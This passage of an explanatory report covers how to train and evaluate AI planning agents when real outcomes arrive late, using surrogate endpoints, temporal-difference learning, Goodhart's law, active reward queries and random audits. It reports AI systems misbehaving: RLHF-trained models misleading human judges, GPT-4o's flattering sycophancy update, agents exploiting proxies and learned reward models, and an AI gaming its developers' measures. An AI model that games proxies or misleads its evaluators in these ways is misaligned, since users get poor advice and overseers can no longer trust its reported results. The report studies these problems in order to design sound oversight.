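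Many of the remaining questions may depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues point out that the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to many questions about 2025. A model that simply assumed the right winner would look like an excellent forecaster, and one that assumed the wrong winner would look terrible. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this reduces the useful sample:

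effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of questions in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If 5,120 questions fell into groups of 40 with a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only about as much information as 580 independent questions. These group sizes are invented, but the training data for Future-as-Label covered just seven months and one presidential election. More questions about the same months would add little, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

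Related questions are still useful for training. Ye and colleagues asked about each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training on these tasks instead of asking about each event once improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626, with the largest gain on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The added tasks had the same outcomes but gave the model more practice at forecasting from incomplete evidence.

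### Forecasting is easier to score than deciding

Future-as-Label can score four different forecasts against one outcome because the forecasts do not affect the event. Scoring plans for a heating firm this way runs into the missing-counterfactual problem, because each plan would lead to different results and the accounts cover only what happened under the owner's plan. If the owner raised prices by 5% and the model would have raised them by 15%, the accounts do not show how many customers would have left after the larger increase.

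Good forecasting is still useful for decisions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that leading models judged real ventures much better than experienced managers and trained investors did, in a tournament held before anyone knew the ventures' outcomes. The study doesn't show whether models can also devise a good strategy.

A model can learn to predict the results of particular actions if its data include those results. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a simulated robot task, training on actual outcomes kept a model's probabilities accurate, while training on a judge's comparisons distorted them. But a firm, unlike a simulator, cannot replay the same situation with a different action.

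### Estimating the value of a different policy

When different people took different actions in similar situations, their records can partly replace the missing outcomes. Off-policy estimation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would have done. A common method, inverse-probability weighting, gives more weight to actions that were rare in the record:

estimated value = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)

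For record i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action and rᵢ is the result. π is the probability that the new policy would take that action in that situation, and b is the probability that the original decision-makers would take it.

Suppose 200 heating firms either raised their prices or held them. Prices went up at 80 of the 100 firms with few rivals and at 20 of the 100 with many rivals.

| Type of firm | Number that raised prices | Their average profit | Number that held prices | Their average profit |
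|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | 80 | $100,000 | 20 | $80,000 |
| Many rivals | 20 | $20,000 | 80 | $40,000 |

Firms that raised prices made $84,000 on average, $36,000 more than the $48,000 made by firms that held them. Not all of that difference came from raising prices, because most of the firms that raised them had few rivals and would have earned more anyway.

To estimate what would happen if every firm raised prices, the method weights each firm that did raise prices by 1/0.8 = 1.25 if it had few rivals and by 1/0.2 = 5 if it had many. The estimate is (80 × 1.25 × $100,000 + 20 × 5 × $20,000) / 200 = $60,000. The same calculation for holding prices everywhere gives $60,000, so neither rule is better overall. Raising prices only where there are few rivals gives $70,000, and the method can estimate this even though the owners did not follow that rule consistently.

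The method works only if the new policy chooses actions that somebody took. If no firm with many rivals had raised prices, b would be zero for that action, and we could not estimate its outcome from the record. If one in a hundred had done so, that firm would count a hundred times, and a chance event that affected it, such as a mild winter, could determine the estimate.

The probabilities in b also have to be right, and firms rarely record them. An owner might raise prices after hearing that a rival is about to close, a reason that wouldn't appear in the accounts. The method would then attribute profits from the rival's closure to the price rise.

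When plans have many parts, few recorded plans match the model's choices on every part. If a plan has twenty yes-or-no choices and the original owners would have agreed with the model on each one 80% of the time, about 1% of plans match on all twenty, or about 115 usable plans out of 10,000. If they would have agreed on each choice only half the time, there would probably be none. Records are therefore much more useful for testing small changes to common practice than for testing original strategies.

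### Are 10,000 historical plans enough?

In a 2021 exchange about training AI on long tasks, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. The number is plausible, because the study of company reports used one year of filings from 1,953 firms, and a little over five years of filings from those firms would cover 10,000 company-years.

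Company reports describe risks and results, but they usually don't include all the choices managers made or the options they rejected. Internal budgets and board papers written before the results came in would be better examples of plans. Banks, franchisors and accountants may hold thousands of these for small firms, but developers would need permission to use them and would have to pay people to match them with later accounts. Private records would reduce leakage because a model is unlikely to have read a small firm's accounts, although it would still know about events that affected the firm, such as a recession or a mild winter.

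The usefulness of 10,000 plans depends on what a developer wants from them. They could help a model that already knows a lot about business to predict which ordinary plans will succeed. Future-as-Label improved forecasts with about half as many examples, although over much shorter horizons. Christiano similarly argued that predicting how people will evaluate a result is often much easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it.

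Ten thousand plans could also show whether raising prices affects how often plans succeed. If a random half of the firms had raised prices and about 50% of plans usually succeed, a difference of about three percentage points would be detectable, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two groups. The real precision would be lower because owners do not choose at random and firms in the same year share the same economy.

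Christiano's suggestion is therefore reasonable for teaching a model to judge familiar plans, but much weaker for teaching it to find better ones. This weakness matters most for plans that people could not have carried out before. A heating firm that uses AI agents for most of its office work might hire, price and advertise in ways that no heating firm tried in 2019. Collecting more plans from 2019 would not show whether these new methods work.

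## Early signs and learned predictors of late outcomes

A heating firm that tries new methods can still learn something before December. A developer could reward the planning agent for the number of customers who have renewed by March. Renewals would then be a proxy, an earlier measurement that the developer uses in place of the year's profit to score the plan.

A proxy is good for training only if the decisions that improve it also improve the late outcome, so a correlation between the two is not enough. Firms with many contract renewals in March usually have profitable years, partly because well-run firms both keep their customers and control their costs. But an agent could also win renewals by selling contracts at half price, and the firm would lose money on every one.

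### When an early sign can replace the late outcome

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, because a trial that counts deaths can take many years. They often use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as the size of a tumour. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. His main condition, in simplified form, is

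P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

To stand in for a late outcome, an early sign must help predict it, and once we know the sign, also knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction. Suppose the early sign is contract renewals and the late outcome is profit. Renewals fail the second condition if the agent can offer half-price contracts, because two firms that each renewed 90% of their customers will have very different profits if only one gave the discount.

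A surrogate can therefore be valid for some treatments and not for others. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. He also shows how hard it is to meet the condition even with a sensible surrogate. If researchers judge breast cancer screening by how many women develop advanced cancer instead of how many die, they must define "advanced" broadly enough that cancers outside the definition carry almost no risk of death. The definition must also be narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened.

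The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known example of a surrogate that failed. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to suppress the extra beats with drugs. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers tried three drugs on 2,309 such patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 assigned to a matching placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on those two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

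Every patient in the comparison had already responded well by the early measure. A model trained to choose drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would have learned to prescribe encainide and flecainide, and more heart recordings would only have made it more confident in that choice. The drugs must have affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not measure. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths, which came from both disturbed heart rhythms and shock after new heart attacks.

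Doctors may also have applied the trial's result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that they extended it to patients with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence. Whether a surrogate is reliable depends on the treatment and the patients.

### Combining several early signs

A single early sign rarely captures everything that a decision changes. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several, weighting each by how well it predicts the late outcome. The method requires data from an experiment that records the early signs and who received the treatment. It also requires older records of the early signs and the late outcome, which need not show who received the treatment.

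In the simplest case, the estimated effect on the late outcome is

effect on Y = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

The weights γ₁ and γ₂ come from the older records and are unrelated to the discount γ in reinforcement learning. Suppose that in heating firms' past accounts, each extra percentage point of renewals is associated with $3,000 more profit, and each extra emergency call-out with $400 less. If a trial of a new plan raises renewals by 4 points and adds 10 call-outs by March, the index predicts 4 × $3,000 − 10 × $400, or $8,000 more profit.

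The method rests on three assumptions. The experiment must assign treatments at random, or at least in a way that the participants' recorded characteristics fully explain. The early signs together must satisfy Prentice's condition. And the early signs must predict the outcome the same way in the experiment as in the older records. This last assumption would fail if, for example, a recession had changed what a renewal is worth.

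No one can test Prentice's condition with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues also prove that if the condition might fail by any amount, and the outcome is unbounded, the data are compatible with any effect. Anyone who uses the index has to argue for the condition from knowledge of how the treatment works, or check it against real late outcomes.

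They ran such a check on a job-training programme that California set up in the 1980s for people on welfare. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and tracked their employment for nine years. On average over that time, the programme raised the employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the later Riverside results aside and tried to predict them from the early ones, using weights from 13,725 people in three other places. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue:

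| Quarters of early results | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The naive estimate was almost twice the true effect because the programme's benefit faded. But with only one quarter of data, the index was far too low, and nobody could have known that six quarters would be enough without the nine-year results. The weights came from people followed for all nine years, so the method saves time on a new programme only if somebody has already waited for the results of an earlier one. For that reason, Athey and colleagues propose a library that records which early signs have worked for which kinds of programme.

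Older records can also be misleading when something unmeasured affects both the early sign and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index then tends to overestimate effects, and that a change could even raise early engagement while reducing the number of people who stay. For example, loyal customers renew early and also recommend the firm to their neighbours, but persuading a reluctant customer to renew early would add a renewal and no recommendations.

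### How often early signs mislead

Online platforms have the most experience with proxies, because large ones run more than 10,000 experiments a year and care about results that arrive long after most of those experiments end. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most thought that changes that help in the short run seldom do harm in the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results 95% of the time. The experts also found that a complicated index often predicts a late outcome no better than an early measurement of the same outcome, such as first-week activity when the aim is to predict activity six months later.

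The exceptions tend to involve quality and price. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising above the comparison group's. In games, charging players aggressively can raise revenue until they leave. A heating firm's plan is largely about price and quality of service, so it is one of the exceptions.

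The favourable figures also describe modest changes that employees thought worth testing, so they do not show how often an early sign would mislead if a model searched thousands of options for the one that raised it most. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to that case, because it used proxies to learn a rule for choosing which customers to target. A rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. A rule learned from a surrogate index did better, and the index's estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the rule learned from the index and the one learned from the true outcome had little statistical power.

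### Learning from changes in a prediction

In reinforcement learning, a change in the value function's estimate can act as feedback before the final result is known. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal analysis of this idea, called temporal-difference learning. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. An ordinary learning method waits for Saturday's weather, but temporal-difference learning uses Tuesday's forecast right away to raise future forecasts made in conditions like Monday's.

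The simplest version, which Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* calls TD(0), makes this update:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

V(Sₜ) is the estimated value of the current situation, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows, and V(Sₜ₊₁) is the estimated value of the next situation. γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose the heating firm's year has three stages: January, spring and autumn. The only reward is a profit of $100,000 in December, and the firm earns it every year. With α at 0.5, no discount and every estimate starting at zero, the values in thousands of dollars develop like this:

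| | January | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| After two years | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| After three years | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |

In the second year, for example, the spring estimate moves halfway from 0 to the autumn estimate of 50. The January estimate doesn't change until the third year, because information about profit moves back only one stage each year. Other versions of the method pass it back faster, but all of them need some actual December results to start from.

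The benefit comes once the later estimates are good. If past firms in a similar position in spring went on to earn $80,000, the model can raise its January estimate for a plan from $60,000 to $70,000 as soon as the firm reaches that position. *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares this to a driver going home from a new office who joins the same highway as before. The driver already knows how long the trip from the highway takes and has to learn only the part before it. A new kind of plan might likewise lead to a familiar position by spring.

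This works only if the description of the firm in spring includes everything about the plan that still affects profit, which is another form of Prentice's condition. If the description records the number of renewals but not the discounts that led to them, the value function will overrate the half-price plan, just as a single proxy would.

Discounting can also make a late result count for almost nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, a reward a year away counts for 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.5%, of its value. An agent would then accept $30 today in exchange for losing $1,000 next year. Raising γ to about 0.998 per day keeps roughly half the value of a reward a year away, but it also lets more of the year's chance events affect the score. Developers can instead apply the discount per action, so that a year's wait doesn't by itself reduce the reward's value.

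### Dividing a late reward among earlier steps

*RUDDER* (2018) introduced a method that avoids passing information slowly from one stage to the next. A neural network reads a completed episode step by step and predicts its final return. The method then rewards each step according to how much it changed the prediction. Suppose the network predicts a profit of $50,000 from the plan alone, $80,000 after the firm hires an engineer, and $70,000 after it cuts its advertising, which is what the firm earns. The hire receives a reward of $30,000 and the advertising cut receives −$10,000, so the agent learns about each decision directly.

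On an artificial task, RUDDER's learning time was almost independent of the delay. Monte Carlo learning, which uses only the final return, took about three times as long as RUDDER when the reward came 10 steps late, and about 19 times as long when it came 50 steps late. But the task was simple enough for a computer to repeat thousands of times. RUDDER's network can learn to predict returns only from episodes that have ended, so the method helps with credit assignment but does not shorten the calendar time spent waiting for outcomes.

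Later researchers mostly looked for ways to divide the return that were simpler or needed less computation, according to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023). Some methods train a network to choose step rewards that add up to the episode's return. This takes a lot of computation in long episodes, so one method fits the total from a random selection of steps. Another gives every step an equal share. Over many episodes, a useful action appears more often in the successful ones, so it collects a higher average reward.

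### Predicting slow human judgments

Sometimes the late outcome is a person's considered opinion. An expert might need a day to decide whether a research proposal is sound, and developers can't pay for a day's work on every training example. A reward model can predict the expert's verdict, but it needs to learn from slow judgments, because a model that learns from quick ones will predict what people think at first glance.

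Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict what people would conclude after more thought, using algorithms that combined a few slow judgments with many fast ones. They collected 25,174 judgments from more than 800 people, who made rough numerical estimates and judged whether political statements were true. The results were inconclusive, and the researchers reported that their dataset had serious limitations and that testing the idea would require a better one.

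Language models have since made the prediction easier to attempt because they can read the question and the arguments, but reward models still usually learn from judgments that people make in minutes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether models' answers were correct. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but not more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often.

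The form of the judgments creates another difficulty. Developers often ask which of two answers is better and train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns such comparisons into scores. In the simulated robot task mentioned earlier, Shi and colleagues took an accurate model and trained it with this formula, using a judge that truthfully chose whichever of two descriptions was closer to what happened. The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulation under those conditions, because a description of such an outcome can still be the closer of the two.

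More comparisons did not help, but using a formula that accounted for the judge's rule avoided this distortion with the same comparisons. The experiment covers one small task and one model, but it gives developers a reason not to treat a score learned from comparisons as the probability that a plan will succeed.

### How optimisation breaks a proxy

A proxy that works well as a measurement can fail once someone tries to maximise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, each needing different precautions.

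In the regressional form, choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If G is the goal and M is the proxy, then

M = G + noise

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans whose true profits have a standard deviation of about $10,000, and a predictor's errors have the same standard deviation. The plan with the highest predicted profit will appear to be about $46,000 better than average, but its expected advantage is only about $23,000. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any imperfect measure. It is also the mildest of the effects they describe, because the chosen plan is still expected to be better than average.

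Extremal failures occur when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond its observed range. Heating firms that reach customers within four hours may keep more of them than firms that take two days. An agent optimising for response time might bankrupt the firm by hiring enough engineers to reach every customer in ten minutes.

A causal failure can occur well within the usual range, because the agent changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. One expert in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a platform that might find that people who are active after seven days are often still active after sixty, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on the seventh day would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on the sixtieth as it did before. The half-price contracts and the heart drugs are similar cases.

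In the adversarial form, someone with different aims responds to the measure. If the heating firm pays its sales staff for each renewal, they may sign up customers who they know will cancel in April. An AI system could game its developers' measures in the same way if training had given it different aims from theirs. More data could correct the model of response times, but it would not stop people from gaming the measure, and they might get better at it with practice.

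### User ratings and automatic tests

OpenAI ran into the problem with user ratings. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's agreeableness.

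Users rated answers before they could know whether the advice was any good, and OpenAI's other checks did not make up for this. Results looked good in automatic evaluations and in a small user trial, but the trial also measured immediate reactions. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The company had changed several things at once and presented its explanation as an early assessment, so the episode does not show how much of the change in the model's behaviour came from the ratings alone.

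Programming offers a better-measured case. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a shared software project, to review 296 code changes written by AI. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with automatic tests. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the project, or for not properly solving the problem.

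The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The agents also could not revise their work after a review, as human programmers normally can. But the gap exists in programming, a field where people regard work as easy to check. A maintainer's approval is also only a proxy for whether the code will still be easy to change in three years.

### Re-checking the proxy

The remedy is to keep comparing the proxy with late outcomes, and to correct or replace it when it stops predicting them. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. Even a few are valuable for testing an existing index, but learning the weights from experiments requires at least one long experiment for each early sign in the index, and many companies have too few.

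Checks of whether an early sign predicts a late outcome can mislead. Companies usually stop an experiment early when the first results look terrible, so they have little evidence on whether a bad early sign predicts a bad late outcome. Chance can also make an early sign look more predictive than it is. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its early and its late results will look good, even if the treatment did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves and comparing the early result from one half with the late result from the other.

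The check also has to cover the kind of decision the model now makes. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index learned from experiments with notifications could be very misleading for changes to a ranking system, and that even an index for notifications goes out of date as the notifications change. Training causes the same problem, because each update can lead the model to make decisions unlike those on which developers tested the proxy.

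For the heating firm, every check takes a year and requires real firms to follow some plans that the proxy rates poorly, to find out whether those ratings are wrong. If the developer updates the agent monthly using renewals, the December accounts will test the plans it wrote in January. An agent that discovered half-price contracts in February could spend the rest of the year getting better at selling them. More frequent updates make this worse unless the developer limits how much the agent can change between checks, which gives up some of the speed that made the proxy attractive. The developer must also decide which late outcomes to pay for, and how many.

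## Choosing which consequences to evaluate in full

A developer who can't afford to follow every heating firm's plan for a year might pay to follow one in a hundred and rely on early signs for the rest. In 2016, Paul Christiano named this kind of problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, but the developer judges the agent on its reward across all of them.

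The simplest approach, discarding the episodes without rewards, makes learning very slow. Christiano hoped that an agent could use those episodes to learn almost as quickly as if it had seen every reward. An episode without a reward still shows how the world responds to an action, and the agent can learn to predict the missing reward. For example, a cleaning robot's true reward might be a person's detailed inspection of an office. After a few inspections, the robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result well, and later that looking for visible dirt works nearly as well and takes less effort.

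He also hoped that occasional true rewards would discourage cheating. If a robot sweeps dirt under the rug, visible dirt stops predicting the inspection result, so the robot loses a useful source of feedback.

Early experiments with few human evaluations were encouraging. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm using rewards predicted from a small number of human annotations. The arm did almost as well as when it was trained with the true rewards, even though the predictions were imperfect.

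### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide when to look. Each time it acts, it can pay a query cost c to see the reward. It earns the reward either way, and its aim is to maximise total reward minus total query cost. When the agent chooses repeatedly among fixed options, its regret over n decisions is

Rₙ = expected value of Σ (μ* − rₜ + cQₜ)

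Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, rₜ is the reward from decision t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent chose to observe that reward and 0 otherwise.

The query cost makes telling similar options apart add much more to regret. If two options differ by Δ in average reward, finding the better one takes roughly 1/Δ² trials. When rewards are visible without a query, each trial of the worse option loses only Δ, for a total of about 1/Δ. When each observation costs c, the total is about c/Δ², because c stays the same however small Δ is. In the worst case, regret over n decisions then grows as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For a million decisions, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

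Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy for choosing among fixed options is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't query learns nothing new about the rewards and has fewer decisions left that an answer could improve, so a query that isn't worth making now won't be worth making later. The agent should also never query the reward of a situation it cannot avoid, such as the opening position in chess, because the answer could not change what it does.

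They warn against treating their small experiments as a rigorous test. In one, an agent that never queried did remarkably well when queries were expensive.

### When another query pays for itself

Suppose the heating firm earns $50 a year from each customer on its standard contract. A new contract would earn either $60 or $30, with equal chances. Its expected value is $45, so without more information the firm would keep the standard contract. A full evaluation costs $2,000 and shows which figure is right. Half the time it reveals a gain of $10 per customer, so it pays for itself if

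0.5 × $10 × (number of customers still to sign) > $2,000

The firm should therefore pay for the evaluation if more than 400 customers have yet to sign. The evaluation is worth $5,000 if 1,000 customers have yet to sign, but only $1,500 if 300 have.

Suppose a cheaper, noisier evaluation costs $200 and is right only 65% of the time. The firm should switch contracts only if the new one has more than a two-thirds chance of earning $60. One favourable result raises that chance from 50% to 65%, so a single evaluation can't change the firm's choice and is worth nothing on its own. Two independent favourable results raise the chance to 78%, which is enough to justify switching. For 1,000 customers, a pair of evaluations is worth about $890 and costs $400.

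A greedy rule, which considers only the next query, would never request the first evaluation. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change the agent's decision, then compares their total cost with the expected loss from committing now. In their tests, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better across different query costs.

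All of this assumes that the agent sees a reward as soon as it requests it, a simplification that Krueger and colleagues point out. If the $2,000 evaluation takes a year and 700 of the 1,000 customers sign in the meantime, the result can help with only 300 contracts, so the firm should not buy the evaluation. Delay also makes it harder to see one result before deciding whether to buy another evaluation, because the firm must either order both at once or wait two years.

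### Choosing questions and replacing costly rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) applies selective querying to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. If its confidence is high, training treats the prediction as correct, using it as a "pseudo-label". If its confidence is low, the method collects the real preference.

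The method used 32,000 preference labels, compared with 62,000 for ordinary training, and averaged slightly higher across six benchmarks (59.01 against 58.66). But it did worse on three of the six, including grade-school mathematics. Ordinary training had reached 58.60 after about 35,700 labels, so stopping it early would have saved nearly as many. When Ji and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels, which the model predicts itself, and kept only the selective querying, the average fell to 58.50 or less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the pseudo-labels rather than the selective querying.

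Savings can be much larger when the reward is slow to compute. In *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to approximate slow reward calculations and regularly updated the networks with true values for a few of the cases the agent had reached.

| Task | True evaluations | Evaluations by the learned substitute | Ratio |
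|---|---|---|---|
| Design molecules with a desired property | 4,000 | 200,000 | 50 |
| Improve a given molecule in five steps | 4,000 | 25,000 | 6.25 |
| Reduce the drag on a wing | 3,000 | 9,000,000 | 3,000 |

Each true evaluation of the wing took two to three minutes, so nine million in sequence would take about 40 years, while 3,000 take about five days. The count of 4,000 for the molecules appears to leave out the roughly 134,000 known molecules that the network learned from at the start, so the molecule figures are less impressive than they look.

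The updates mattered most when the agent moved far from the starting data. In one molecule design task, an agent trained with a substitute that was never updated learned to exploit the substitute's errors, and found molecules that scored well but lacked the desired property. In the five-step task, where the molecules stayed close to familiar ones, the updates made no clear difference. Eberhard and colleagues say that their method doesn't suit delayed rewards, because it must be able to evaluate any case immediately.

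### Results with language models in 2026

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied mathematics problems when a developer can afford correct answers for only some of them. A common substitute is a majority vote, in which the model answers a problem several times and training treats the most frequent answer as correct. This helps at first, but when the most frequent answer is wrong, training makes it even more frequent, and performance eventually collapses.

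The CARE method first estimates which majority answers are reliable and keeps those. For the rest, it obtains the correct answer where a correction would change the training update most, and it discards the others. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Source of the answers used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.39 |
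| Majority vote for every problem | 36.52 |
| Correct answers for a random 20%, majority vote for the rest | 35.46 |
| Correct answers for the 20% with the most harmful errors, majority vote for the rest | 39.51 |
| CARE, with correct answers for 20% | 43.59 |
| Correct answers for every problem | 44.59 |

The fourth row is an idealised comparison, because finding the most harmful errors requires knowing all the answers in advance. CARE still did better, which suggests that discarding doubtful guesses mattered at least as much as choosing which answers to obtain. The other methods also improved when Wang and colleagues trained them only on the obtained answers. With a model half the size, CARE fell further short of full supervision, scoring 37.07 against 41.14.

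Two other papers report needing fewer preference labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) matched or beat the results of training on standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 choices between answers to match ordinary training on 200,000. For each prompt, their model writes sixteen answers, and 100 small networks predict which answer in each pair a person would choose. The method then collects a label for the pair on which the networks disagree most.

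Asghari and colleagues also predict, by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving at a million choices. Their experiment used an AI model trained on real human choices in place of people, so the saving with real people could differ.

The larger problem for slow outcomes is that the method reduces the number of labels it needs by updating the model after every 64 choices. Collecting 20,000 choices therefore takes more than 300 rounds, whereas the ordinary training that the method outperformed collects all its choices before changing the model. Frequent updates are worthwhile when a choice takes seconds, but if each round took a year, the method would take more than 300 years. Asghari and colleagues leave delayed consequences to future work.

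### Correcting a proxy with random audits

A developer may also want to know how good the agent's plans are on average. Here an occasional full evaluation can correct a cheap proxy, even one that is badly wrong. The developer scores every plan with the proxy, evaluates a random sample in full, and adds the average difference:

estimated average = (average proxy score of all plans) + (average of full result − proxy score in the sample)

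Suppose an agent has written 10,000 plans, and a model uses early signs to predict an average profit of $60,000 per plan. In a random sample of the plans, audited profits average $8,000 less than predicted, so the estimated average for all the plans is $52,000. The sample measures how optimistic the model is, so the estimate can correct for it.

The saving depends on how well the proxy explains the differences between plans. If profits have a standard deviation of $20,000, then auditing 400 plans without using the proxy gives a standard error of $20,000/√400, or $1,000. If the predictor explains three quarters of the variance in profits, its errors have only a quarter of that variance, and their standard deviation is $10,000. Auditing 100 plans then gives a standard error of $10,000/√100, which is also $1,000. At $2,000 an audit, the proxy saves $600,000. In general, for a well-calibrated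 proxy and many more plans than audits,

audits needed with the proxy = (1 − share of variance explained) × audits needed without it

If the agent learns to raise the early signs directly, the estimate becomes less precise. For example, if the share of variance explained by those signs fell from three quarters to one quarter, the standard error from 100 audits would rise from $1,000 to about $1,700. Fresh random audits would still keep the estimate right on average, but audits of plans from before the change would not ensure this.

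The same correction can provide rewards for training. If the developer audits each plan with probability q, the reward is

reward = proxy score, if the plan is not audited

reward = proxy score + (full result − proxy score) / q, if it is audited

Suppose the predictor scores a plan at $60,000, the true profit is $50,000, and q is 10%. The reward is $60,000 nine times in ten and −$40,000 one time in ten, which averages to the true $50,000. But the two possible rewards differ by $100,000, so training needs many plans to average out the noise.

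Auditing less often can also make each audit more thorough for the same budget. Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* makes this point about a human overseer who checks each of an AI's answers with only a small probability. A budget of $20 per plan pays for either a quick look at every plan or a $2,000 audit of one plan in a hundred.

### Why the audits must be random and secret

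The correction works because the audited plans represent the rest. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of plans but overrates the other 10%, which offer half-price contracts, by $50,000 each. The correct adjustment to the average is −$5,000. If the developer suspected the half-price plans and made them half of the audits, the adjustment would be −$25,000. If the developer audited only firms that volunteered, and none of them offered half-price contracts, the adjustment would be zero. Choosing more audits in either of these ways would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

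This conflicts with advice, such as that in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, to evaluate the most informative cases rather than a random subset. A developer can do both by giving every plan some chance of an audit, making that chance higher for doubtful plans, and dividing each difference by the plan's chance of being audited, as in the off-policy estimates from past records. Or the developer can split the budget between random audits to measure the average and targeted audits to look for particular problems. Targeted audits are needed to find rare disasters. If one plan in a thousand would bankrupt a firm, 100 random audits have about a 90% chance of missing every such plan.

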